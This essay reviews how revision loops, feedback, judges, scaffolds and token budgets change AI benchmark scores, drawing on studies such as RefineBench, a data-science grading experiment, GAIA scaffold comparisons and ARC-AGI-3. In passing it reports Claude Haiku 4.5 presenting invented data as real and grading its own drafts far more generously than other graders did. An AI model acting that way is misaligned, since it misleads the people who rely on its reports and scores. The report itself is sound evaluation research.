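*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared self-revision with guided revision on 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields, including essays in law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and GPT-4.1 decided whether an answer met each one. In guided revision, the model being tested then received the items its answer had failed. In self-revision, it received no comments and could stop when it was satisfied. Each model wrote up to five versions, and a version passed only if it met every item.

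| Model | First version passed | Last version, self-revision | Last version, guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| o3-mini | 19.5% | 18.7% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

None of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 points from self-revision. The rule that every item must pass may hide small improvements. If the items were independent, a model that met 89% of them would satisfy a ten-item checklist only 31% of the time. But the rule can't explain everything, because the share of items that DeepSeek-R1 met also fell. After the first version, it wrote about 70% less reasoning and mostly checked its previous answer for consistency instead of looking for a better one.

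Self-revision was more useful in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Many of the law problems are essay questions from the California bar exam, which are closer to article writing than mathematics problems are. But GPT-5 revised poorly in law and better in mathematics and statistics, so the subject alone doesn't determine whether self-revision works.

The critic and the judge used the same checklist, so a model that did exactly as told was bound to score well. The guided scores therefore don't prove that models can fix almost anything once someone points it out. The researchers built most of the checklists from reference answers, with the help of language models, and then reviewed them by hand. Some items may therefore contain part of the answer, like the flood criterion about a forecast that arrived nine hours late.

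In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete checklist for its revisions without saying which items it had failed, and its final pass rate rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. Giving it only the failed items, as in guided revision, raised the rate to 94.7%. So about 45 of the 63 extra points came from having the judge's criteria, and the rest from being told which items it had failed. Providing the checklist for the first version might have captured much of that gain without any revision.

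Models also fixed little that the feedback didn't cover. When the researchers revealed only half of each checklist, the models fixed those items but still struggled with the rest.

### Acting on correct criticism

Good criticism doesn't help a model that can't act on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, isolated this problem by using requirements that a program can check perfectly, such as an exact number of words, a particular word in a particular position, or a set number of sentences without certain words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times.

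Even with complete and correct feedback, average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Among the smaller models, size predicted success poorly. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 79.4% of the exact-length tasks, while the much larger Qwen3 32B succeeded in only 30.0%.

When both models started from drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B hit the required length in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%, so the difference did not come from the quality of the first drafts. Some models barely responded to the feedback. One version of Qwen3 typically left its word count unchanged whether the program's instruction was to cut ten words or add twenty. In failed loops, the model often returned a draft identical to an earlier one.

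An evaluator whose house style calls for 800 words can therefore let a revision loop correct the length if the model is strong and recent, but should first check that a weaker model can follow the correction. The experiment is weaker evidence about comments such as "this explanation doesn't follow from the sources", because no program can list every such fault and the model has to think about the subject to fix them.

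### Better criticism or simply more work?

A model in a revision loop receives criticism, but it also gets more time and a fresh start. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) separated these effects with seven recent models. Each model had to find a dataset, analyse it with code and write a short paper, a task fairly close to researching and writing an article. A grader then scored the project against 26 criteria and commented on each one, and the writer revised the project twice. Every model worked with every grader, including itself, three times.

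The average score rose from 59% to 76%. The first revision added 13 points and the second added 5. To find out what the comments contributed, Alexander had the writers revise the same first drafts twice without comments, and also produce new projects in one long session with the same total limits on time and tool use. The six graders other than the writer then scored each result.

| Writer | One long session | Two revisions without comments | Two revisions with comments |
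|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 78% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 8% | 45% |
| All seven models | 63% | 65% | 73% |

Graders' comments helped most when the writer had broken a rule without recognising it. They made almost no difference for the two strongest writers. Haiku 4.5, an older and weaker model, gained a great deal because it kept presenting invented data as real, which earned an automatic zero, and didn't correct this until a grader pointed it out.

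The gains from comments were far smaller here than in *RefineBench*, where most large models gained more than 50 points. One likely reason is that Alexander's writers had the grading criteria from the start, so they had less to learn from the comments. His rubric also gives partial credit, so first drafts score higher than they would under an all-or-nothing rule.

The critic's ability also mattered. Haiku 4.5's final projects averaged 45% when Opus 5.5 commented on them and 36% when Haiku 4.5 criticised its own work. GPT-6 Sol ended at 95% with comments from Opus 5.5, 92% with no comments and 91% with comments from Haiku 4.5. Each pairing had only three runs, so the one-point drop with Haiku 4.5's comments may be chance, but the result gives no sign that a weak critic improves a strong writer.

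Revision also did damage, as 26 of the 294 revisions broke a project that had previously run. In 24 of those cases, the writer ran out of time or tool calls before finishing. An evaluator can avoid much of this loss by keeping the earlier version whenever a rewrite fails to run, and can do the same when a revised article is incomplete.

### What a weak judge does to a loop

A program can detect when code crashes, but most revision loops for prose depend on someone's opinion of quality. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) tested whether language models can judge writing quality. They collected 4,729 judgements, mostly from experts, about which of two texts was better written, and counted how often each model agreed. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o agreed 40.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 46.0% and o1 51.7%. The best general-purpose model, o3, reached 64.3%.

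GPT-4o did worst on a set of pairs that each had one human-written and one machine-written text. It agreed with the experts only 7.5% of the time and nearly always chose the machine-written text. A revision loop that relied on this judge would reward the model for habits that experts dislike. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge better, but an evaluator needs to test that before using them in a loop.

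Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained a small model to judge writing, using 1,000 machine-written paragraphs, each paired with a professional writer's edit of it. The model agreed with the collected verdicts 74.3% of the time. Part of this success may come from recognising machine-written text, since it was almost perfect on pairs that set human writing against machine writing. When humans had written both texts, it agreed 67.3% of the time.

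The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the professionals' edits to find and replace weak phrases. For each of 100 first drafts, the fine-tuned model produced 20 edited versions. The judge discarded any that it scored below the draft and picked the best of the rest. Nine professional writers then ranked the first draft, a random one of the edits the judge had kept, and the judge's choice, without seeing the judge's scores. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, in that order, where 1 is best.

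Most of the improvement came from choosing among revisions. A random edited version beat the first draft by 0.17 ranks, and selection added another 0.51. The experts agreed with the judge on 66% of comparisons between two versions, and on 72.2% when the judge's scores differed by more than a point. The passages were only paragraphs, and the researchers say the edited text is still far from expert quality. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a competent judge can improve a model's prose by selecting among revisions that individually help only a little.

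Choosing drafts by score also makes the gain look larger than it is. Suppose a model writes 20 drafts whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's errors have the same standard deviation. On average, the top-scoring draft will score about 2.6 points above the mean but be only 1.3 points better, because half of the apparent gain is luck in the judging. If all 20 drafts were equally good, the winner would still score about 1.9 points above the mean. Scores from a second judge who took no part in the selection would not be inflated in this way, so Chakrabarty and colleagues were right to leave the final verdict to human writers.

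Alexander's experiment shows this kind of false gain. Projects appeared to improve by 32 points when Haiku 4.5 was the grader, compared with 13 to 22 points for the other graders. But Haiku 4.5 had scored seven of the 21 first drafts it graded at zero, and no other grader gave a zero to any of four of those seven. When it stopped giving these zeros, the scores rose sharply. Its grades for its own work were just as unreliable. When every model graded every first draft, Haiku 4.5 gave its own drafts an average of 54%, while Opus 5.5 gave the same drafts 2%.

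A lenient grader hides improvement. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full marks to 51% of the projects it graded. A writer with full marks has no reason to change anything, and no later version can score higher. Random variation in grading can also hide small gains. When a grader scored the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the changes from the second version to the third were smaller than the grader's own variation. A gain of 3 points in a single loop is therefore very weak evidence that the work improved.

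Revision leaves some faults uncorrected because the grader misses them. Alexander took a project that had scored well, planted seven faults in it one at a time, and had each model grade every copy. Only simulated data substantially lowered the score. An article could similarly go through several rounds of revision, reading more smoothly each time, and still give the wrong cause of the flood. The papers in this experiment also grew longer, from a median of about 3,600 words to 4,300. A grader with a list of required contents may well reward the extra length, even if it may not help a reader.

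### An editor's forty comments

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Epoch newsletter writer Anson Ho tried the loop with a human critic. He set current models three tasks from his own work. One was to write an article he had already published, summarizing how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the survey's questions, their outcomes and all the forecasts. He also provided links to several recent newsletters so it could learn their style, and told it not to look at any others because they included the published article.

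The first draft had no graphs or links to its sources, and it left out some of the survey's questions. The writing was stiff, and details about who had taken the survey came near the end. The draft also explained results without evidence. For example, forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark, and the draft attributed this to cybersecurity getting less public attention than coding or mathematics. Ho could find no justification for that explanation in the material.

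Ho thought it unfair to judge the model on this attempt, because his own drafts usually get comments from colleagues. So he gave it two rounds of feedback, totaling about forty comments of one or two sentences each. The model added the graphs and links, but new problems appeared, such as text in the wrong part of a graph. The article also still had stilted prose, unexplained terms and many inaccuracies. Ho found it readable, but with so many small errors that he preferred to write the post himself from scratch.

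In the formula, d was high because an expert read every line, but two rounds weren't enough because f was too low or n was too high. Ho doesn't count the faults, so we can't tell which. He suspects that data analysis, graphs and a lack of information about his preferences held the model back more than the writing. If so, the test partly measured skills that writing from finished graphs would not require.

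The test has other limits, most of which Ho points out. He spent between 30 minutes and an hour on each task, to match how he normally uses AI at work, and says he could have done much more to improve the results. He also notes that some people may be much better than he is at getting good work out of a model. He was the only judge, and he knew which article was the model's and which was his own. The test covered only one article and one model, and stronger Claude models have appeared since, including the Opus 5.5 in Alexander's experiment. Ho put the chance that an AI would write such posts to his liking by the end of 2026, after two rounds of comments, at 5%, and expected even odds only around late 2028 or early 2029, though he describes this forecast as based on "vibes".

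By Huang and colleagues' standard, some of the forty comments belonged in the first prompt. Requests to include graphs, link to sources and cover every question apply to almost any newsletter of this kind, and the sample posts evidently hadn't conveyed them. A fairer test of revision would have put those requirements in the assignment and kept the comments for faults nobody could have listed in advance.

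### Testing the model or the pair

General requests such as "add links to your sources" are repairs, so the result is still a test of the model. Once the comments depend on someone's reading of the draft, the final version is the joint work of the model and the commenter. Even someone who only points out that "the figure for the cybersecurity benchmark is wrong" has done part of the writer's job, because that job includes finding errors.

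Forty comments of one or two sentences each probably come to around a thousand words, which is longer than the whole 800-word flood article. With that much help, a publishable post would have shown only that Ho and Claude Opus 4.5 can write for the newsletter together, not that the model can do so alone. But Ho didn't get a publishable post, and his help makes that failure stronger evidence of the model's limits, because it fell short even with an expert pointing out its mistakes. A more patient editor might still have succeeded.

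A publisher that already employs an editor may still prefer to test the model and editor together. That test should compare them with a human writer who gets the same two rounds of comments from the same editor, and it should count the editor's time. If commenting takes three hours and writing the article from scratch takes two, the pair has failed even if the final draft is excellent.

An evaluator who wants to measure the model alone can score the first draft before anyone comments on it. The evaluator can also have the model revise a copy of that draft with only a standing instruction to check it against the sources. The difference in score between that copy and the version revised using the editor's comments is a fair estimate of what the editor contributed, provided the judges don't know which is which and the editor isn't one of them.

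## How much do tools, scaffolds and token budgets add?

A model that can open the data behind a graph can check a figure itself, which could make some of an editor's comments unnecessary. Tools have little room to help with an exam question, because the model only has to read it and answer. The set-up matters more when an agent repairs a large program, since the work may take dozens of steps and the set-up affects every one.

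Tools let the agent act and see the result, for instance by running a program and reading the error message. When a task produces more text than the model can take in at once, the scaffold handles the context by shortening or dropping earlier text while keeping the task instructions. A larger token budget lets the agent search further and try another approach if the first one fails.

A small reduction in an agent's error rate matters more on longer tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that makes a mistake in 2% of steps will complete 0.98^50, or 36%, of such tasks. If a testing tool lets it catch and repair half of its mistakes, it will complete 0.99^50, or 61%. On a one-step task, the same tool would raise the success rate from 98% to 99%.

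### The same coding model at 33% and 62%

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a Python project and the description of a bug that developers have since fixed. The project's own tests check whether the model's change works. One scaffold, SWE-Agent, adds a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks the code for errors, and a search tool. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that these tools work better than ordinary system commands.

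In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this benchmark with a simple scaffold, and it scored about 33%. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. The researchers explain that top scaffolds usually give the model more tools or more computing power. Many also build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and retrying.

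Some of those 29 points therefore came from removing obstacles and some from engineers' knowledge of how to fix bugs. A company that wants bugs fixed can fairly count both. For forecasting, Pimpale and colleagues made a "low-elicitation" estimate using their own scaffold and a separate "high-elicitation" one that included the best public results. The high estimate follows what people can achieve, but its scaffolds nearly always differ between data points, so gains from better scaffolds can look like gains from better models.

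Other models show smaller but still substantial gaps.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-Agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% (simple scaffold) | 62.2% (best public scaffold) | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2% (custom scaffold) | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless, reported by DeepSeek) | 25 |
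| GPT-5 | Not given | Not given | Up to 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Not given | Not given | Up to 15 |

The figures for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking come from Epoch AI, which considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up this kind of benchmark. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't call the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold at all, which failed the run. They also say that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others. A model may therefore score low because it was optimised for different tools.

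Evaluators also improve their scaffolds over time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, a major upgrade in February 2026 significantly raised scores. It changed the scaffold, the computing environments and the token limits together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. Comparing one model's score from before the upgrade with another's from after it will overstate the difference between the models.

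Today's leading models need much less help on this benchmark. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* (2026), dated 1 September, Claude Opus 5 scores 97% and seven other models score between 93% and 97%, all with the same standard scaffold, Mini-SWE-agent. A better scaffold could add at most 3 points to Opus 5's score.

Scaffolds may still matter for new work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have probably been trained on its problems or solutions. A model that has memorized a fix hardly needs a good search tool to find the bug.

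### The 2023 estimate

The AI Security Institute's figure of five to twenty times more training compute matches a survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed five kinds of improvement made after the main training: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and generating data for further training. They compared these by estimating each one's "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

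Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one, so "five to twenty" is a loose summary. The survey included no new experiments, and each estimate is for a particular improvement on particular tasks. Two improvements worth a factor of five each wouldn't necessarily be worth 25 together, because they might fix the same failures.

Since then, developers have built some of these improvements into the models. A reasoning model, for example, writes out its thoughts without a special prompt. But agents now work on much longer tasks, where tools and large budgets can help more. The old estimate shows that work after training could matter a great deal in 2023, but an evaluator can't use it to calculate how many points a current model is missing.

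### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Scores from different teams rarely isolate the scaffold's effect, because the teams change other things too. Starace (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, giving five models the same questions under three scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and each question has a short answer that a program can check. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each.

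The scaffolds organise the work differently:

- ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-actor-rater gives the model three roles. It plans, carries out the plan with tools, and judges whether the answer needs more work.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a plan without tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

The table gives accuracy on the harder questions, leaving out attempts that failed because of a software fault described below.

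| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 |

The study's headline result is a 28-point gap for Opus, but the scaffold's structure may not have caused it. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Only the two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores with them differed by about 1 point. Structure can still matter, since Haiku scored 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with planner-then-executor, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. Using either planning scaffold for every model would therefore have put Haiku or Gemini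 at a disadvantage.

The software fault affected only the Claude models, mainly under the planning scaffolds. It spoiled 43 of Opus's 258 attempts with planner-actor-rater. Counting those as wrong answers shrinks the gap for Opus from 28 points to 14. Starace prefers to exclude them, which is reasonable because they provide no evidence about the scaffold. But the fault arose after the software had removed earlier web results from the context, so it probably affected long attempts at hard questions. Excluding those would make the planning scaffolds look somewhat too good, so the true gap may lie between 14 and 28 points.

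Even if three scaffolds are equally good, their scores will usually differ by chance, which also creates a gap between the best and worst. For GPT-5.5, no difference between any two scaffolds was statistically clear, so its 6-point gap may be due to chance.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The prediction failed on the harder questions. Perhaps a strong model can answer easy questions under any scaffold, but a poor scaffold can still hold it back on hard ones. All the models ran with reasoning mode off, so we can't tell from the study how large the gaps would be in ordinary use.

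More tool calls didn't mean better results. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. When a tool call failed, the model still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor.

### Raising the token budget

The AI Security Institute has since tested token budgets directly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold. They also used the institute's earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, which covered up to ten models.

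The runs differed from a typical evaluation in three ways. Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, or up to 100 million in the cybersecurity tests. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model's own summary replaced the earlier text (context compaction). The model could also submit new answers up to 999 times. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, feedback showed whether each answer was right (or, in HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other half, feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The software ended a run early when another model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent.

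The table compares scores at the largest budget with scores at a typical published budget. For the two benchmarks with a range of typical budgets, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Task | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
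| Terminal-Bench | Technical tasks for agents | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard set) | Replies to health questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra tokens don't help on every benchmark. Typical budgets on the coding benchmarks are already large, at least at the top of the range, so there was little left to gain. HealthBench's typical budget is small, but models that used a much larger one scored almost the same. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the test had only twelve problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems.

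The chance to submit again had a more general effect. Scores rose from the first answer to the best one in each run, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the latter, the rise was 25 points when the model learned whether it was right and only 9 when it didn't. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions so that a model couldn't work through the options. Even so, telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it information that an ordinary user with a hard question usually can't provide, though a programmer with a set of tests can.

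#### Where scores level off

To decide whether a score was still rising at the largest budget B, McFadyen and colleagues compared it with the score at half that budget:

g = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2

A curve counts as level here if the score rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so a final doubling that adds even a third of a point counts as continued growth. By this test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, although the step up from the typical budget had added only 1.3 points on average. All ten models were still improving on a set of short hacking challenges at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens.

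A score that is "still rising" may therefore be rising very slowly, and an evaluator has to ask whether the next point is worth the extra tokens. A level curve shows only that more tokens stopped helping under this scaffold, and better tools might make the score rise again.

#### Do newer models gain more?

Newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets, except on HealthBench. On the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, they also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. On the other three benchmarks compared, this gain had little to do with a model's age. The newer models' advantage came mainly from solving harder tasks, and solving them more reliably, rather than from using fewer tokens.

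A fixed token budget can make a chart understate progress. Suppose an older model scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 42% with 10 million, while a newer one scores 50% and 65%. The newer model's lead is 10 percentage points at 1 million tokens but 23 at 10 million, because the smaller budget limits the newer model much more than the older one. The evidence that newer models generally gain more from larger budgets is still thin, since the five main benchmarks covered only six models from two developers.

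### A stopped run is an unfinished observation

When an agent runs out of tokens before succeeding, the evaluator can't tell whether it would have succeeded with more. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive.

In the Terminal-Bench runs where models learned whether their answers were right, 65.8% succeeded, 21.0% ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 13.2% ran out of tokens. With an unlimited token budget, the score would be between 65.8% and 79.0%, depending on how many of the runs that ran out of tokens would have succeeded. The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because tasks that use up 10 million tokens tend to be hard.

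Dropping the stopped runs would raise the score to 75.8%, which is too high for the same reason. It is better to report 65.8% as the score at 10 million tokens, along with the number of runs that hit the limit.

On the other four benchmarks, fewer than 8% of runs ran out of tokens, and most failures ended in repeated answers. A larger budget alone would rarely have prevented those failures, so they are better evidence of a limit on what the model could do, though only with this scaffold.

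A token budget can also be part of what an evaluation tests. If a company will pay for only a million tokens per repair, an agent that needs three million is not good enough for that company.

Readers often can't tell which limits applied. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources, and 42 gave no token limit. Epoch AI handles token limits more carefully on SWE-bench Verified. Its scaffold shows the model how many tokens remain after every step, and if the model exceeds the limit, the scaffold submits the work as it stands. A repair that the agent had finished but was still checking can therefore still count. Epoch AI says models reach its limits only when something has gone badly wrong, such as when they get stuck in a loop.

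The same precautions help when the task is to write an article. An agent that uses its whole budget reading about the flood leaves the judges nothing to read and scores zero. An evaluator can avoid this by showing the agent its remaining budget and having it save a draft early.

### Five attempts at a 20% task

An evaluator can also spend a budget on several separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

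1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Counting the best of five makes a weak agent look fairly good, although it has learned nothing new. The user benefits only if something can recognise the successful attempt. Someone who picks one of the five results at random still has a 20% chance of getting a good one.

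Most real checks fall between these cases. Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts are correct, and the agent submits the first solution that passes a test. If the test accepts every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones, each attempt has a 40% chance of passing, and half of the solutions that pass are wrong.

| Attempts | Chance of submitting a correct solution, perfect check | Check that accepts a quarter of wrong solutions | No check |
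|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 20% |

With the imperfect check, no number of attempts can raise the rate above 50%. Software tests are imperfect in this way. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed changes written by AI agents. They would have rejected many that passed the automatic tests.

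Attempts at the same task are rarely independent. An average of 20% could mean that a model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case five attempts would solve no more tasks than one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by splitting a fixed budget into ten runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the average from 42% to 61%. Going by the gain in the table above, each shorter run must have succeeded about 30% of the time, and ten independent runs at that rate would have solved 97% of the tasks. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget added only 3 points, and for the newest models on FrontierMath, one long run did better than ten short ones.

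The institute's main scores also count a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. Scoring only the first or the last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept their correct solutions.

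HealthBench is the closest of these benchmarks to writing an article because its graders judge prose against a list of criteria. An article cannot be checked with a test that passes when the work is right. If an editor would accept one in five of a model's drafts, five independent drafts give a 67% chance of at least one acceptable article, but the editor may have to read all five to find it. The model can save the editor this reading by choosing a draft itself, but how well it chooses depends on how well it judges prose.

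Tools can still check parts of an article. A program can count the words, confirm that every quotation appears in its source, and find broken links. An agent with a search tool can look up which day a dam opened. A larger token budget is likely to help most with faults like these, because the agent can check whether it has fixed them.

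## What does a benchmark measure once the model has been helped?

If a model can use a search tool to check which day the dam opened, its flood article will probably score higher. Whether that score is a better measurement depends on what the evaluator wants to know. It is better for a publisher asking what writers with ordinary software will get from the model, and worse for a researcher asking how well the model works from the six sources alone.

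A benchmark's construct is the ability it is meant to measure, and the score is only evidence about that ability. The same tasks can be used to measure at least four constructs, depending on how much help the model has.

| What the score measures | Set-up for the flood article | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | The assignment, the sources and a plain prompt | What can the model do when nobody has prepared anything for it? |
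| Skill with ordinary good use | Also a style guide, sample articles and a search tool | What will a competent user get? |
| Ceiling under expert effort | Weeks of tuning, a custom scaffold and a choice among many drafts | What could a skilled and well-funded user get? |
| Work of a model and a person | An editor's plan and corrections | What will the two produce together? |

Researchers who track progress from one model to the next usually want the first, because it contains the least work by other people.

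Even "unaided" needs a definition, because every model needs some software to receive a task. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much can depend on that definition.

### The same games at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games played on a grid of coloured cells. The player makes a move, sees the result, and has to work out both the rules and the goal, because nobody explains them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, wanted to measure how efficiently a player learns something new. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score therefore depends on the number of moves. If human testers set a baseline of h moves for a level and the model finishes it in a moves, then

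level score = (h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline to finish a level scores 25% for that level. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and credit for beating the baseline is capped. Reasoning between moves does not lower the score.

A total score of 62.7% could therefore mean that a model finished every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline, or that it was as efficient as people on some levels and never finished the others.

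GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got that score under one scaffold and 99.9% under another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort. These results come from the Semi-Private set, games that ARC Prize doesn't publish but sends to AI companies' servers during tests.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
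|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses differ mainly in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. Astra reasons privately before it moves. The Standard harness gives it all the information needed to solve the game and carries forward any notes it writes, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve that reasoning between requests and to compact long conversations.

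The adapter runs scored higher and cost less at every level of effort. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher under the adapter with no reasoning effort than under the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Oddly, Astra did better in the table under the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. Perhaps a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which it can keep, while a model with a little private reasoning loses that thinking after each move. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation. Chance may also play a part, because each result comes from a single run. For the same reason, the 99.9% is best read as the highest of six scores that average about 98%.

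### Is remembering part of the test?

OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra appeared. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

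OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives no separate result for each change, so we can't tell which mattered more. OpenAI also benefits from high scores and from selling the interface it recommends. But ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a large gain from the same kind of change, which makes OpenAI's result much more credible.

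The best reason to prefer the adapter score is that memory is part of learning. Someone who forgot her train of thought after every move could still play from written notes, but her score would partly measure how well she takes notes. Preserving reasoning also looks like removing an obstacle under the four questions for judging a fix. It adds no information about the games, helps with long tasks of almost any kind, and requires no skill at puzzles. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, get it automatically.

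ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on different grounds. The harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, so the comparison doesn't depend on which company has built the best memory features. ARC Prize also defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The model has all the information it needs and only has to decide what to write down.

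The Standard harness has two other advantages. Outsiders can read the notes, whereas even ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter carries forward. The Standard scores also leave room for improvement. Under the adapter, a better model than Astra could gain almost nothing, and changing Astra's effort level changed its score by at most about 3 points.

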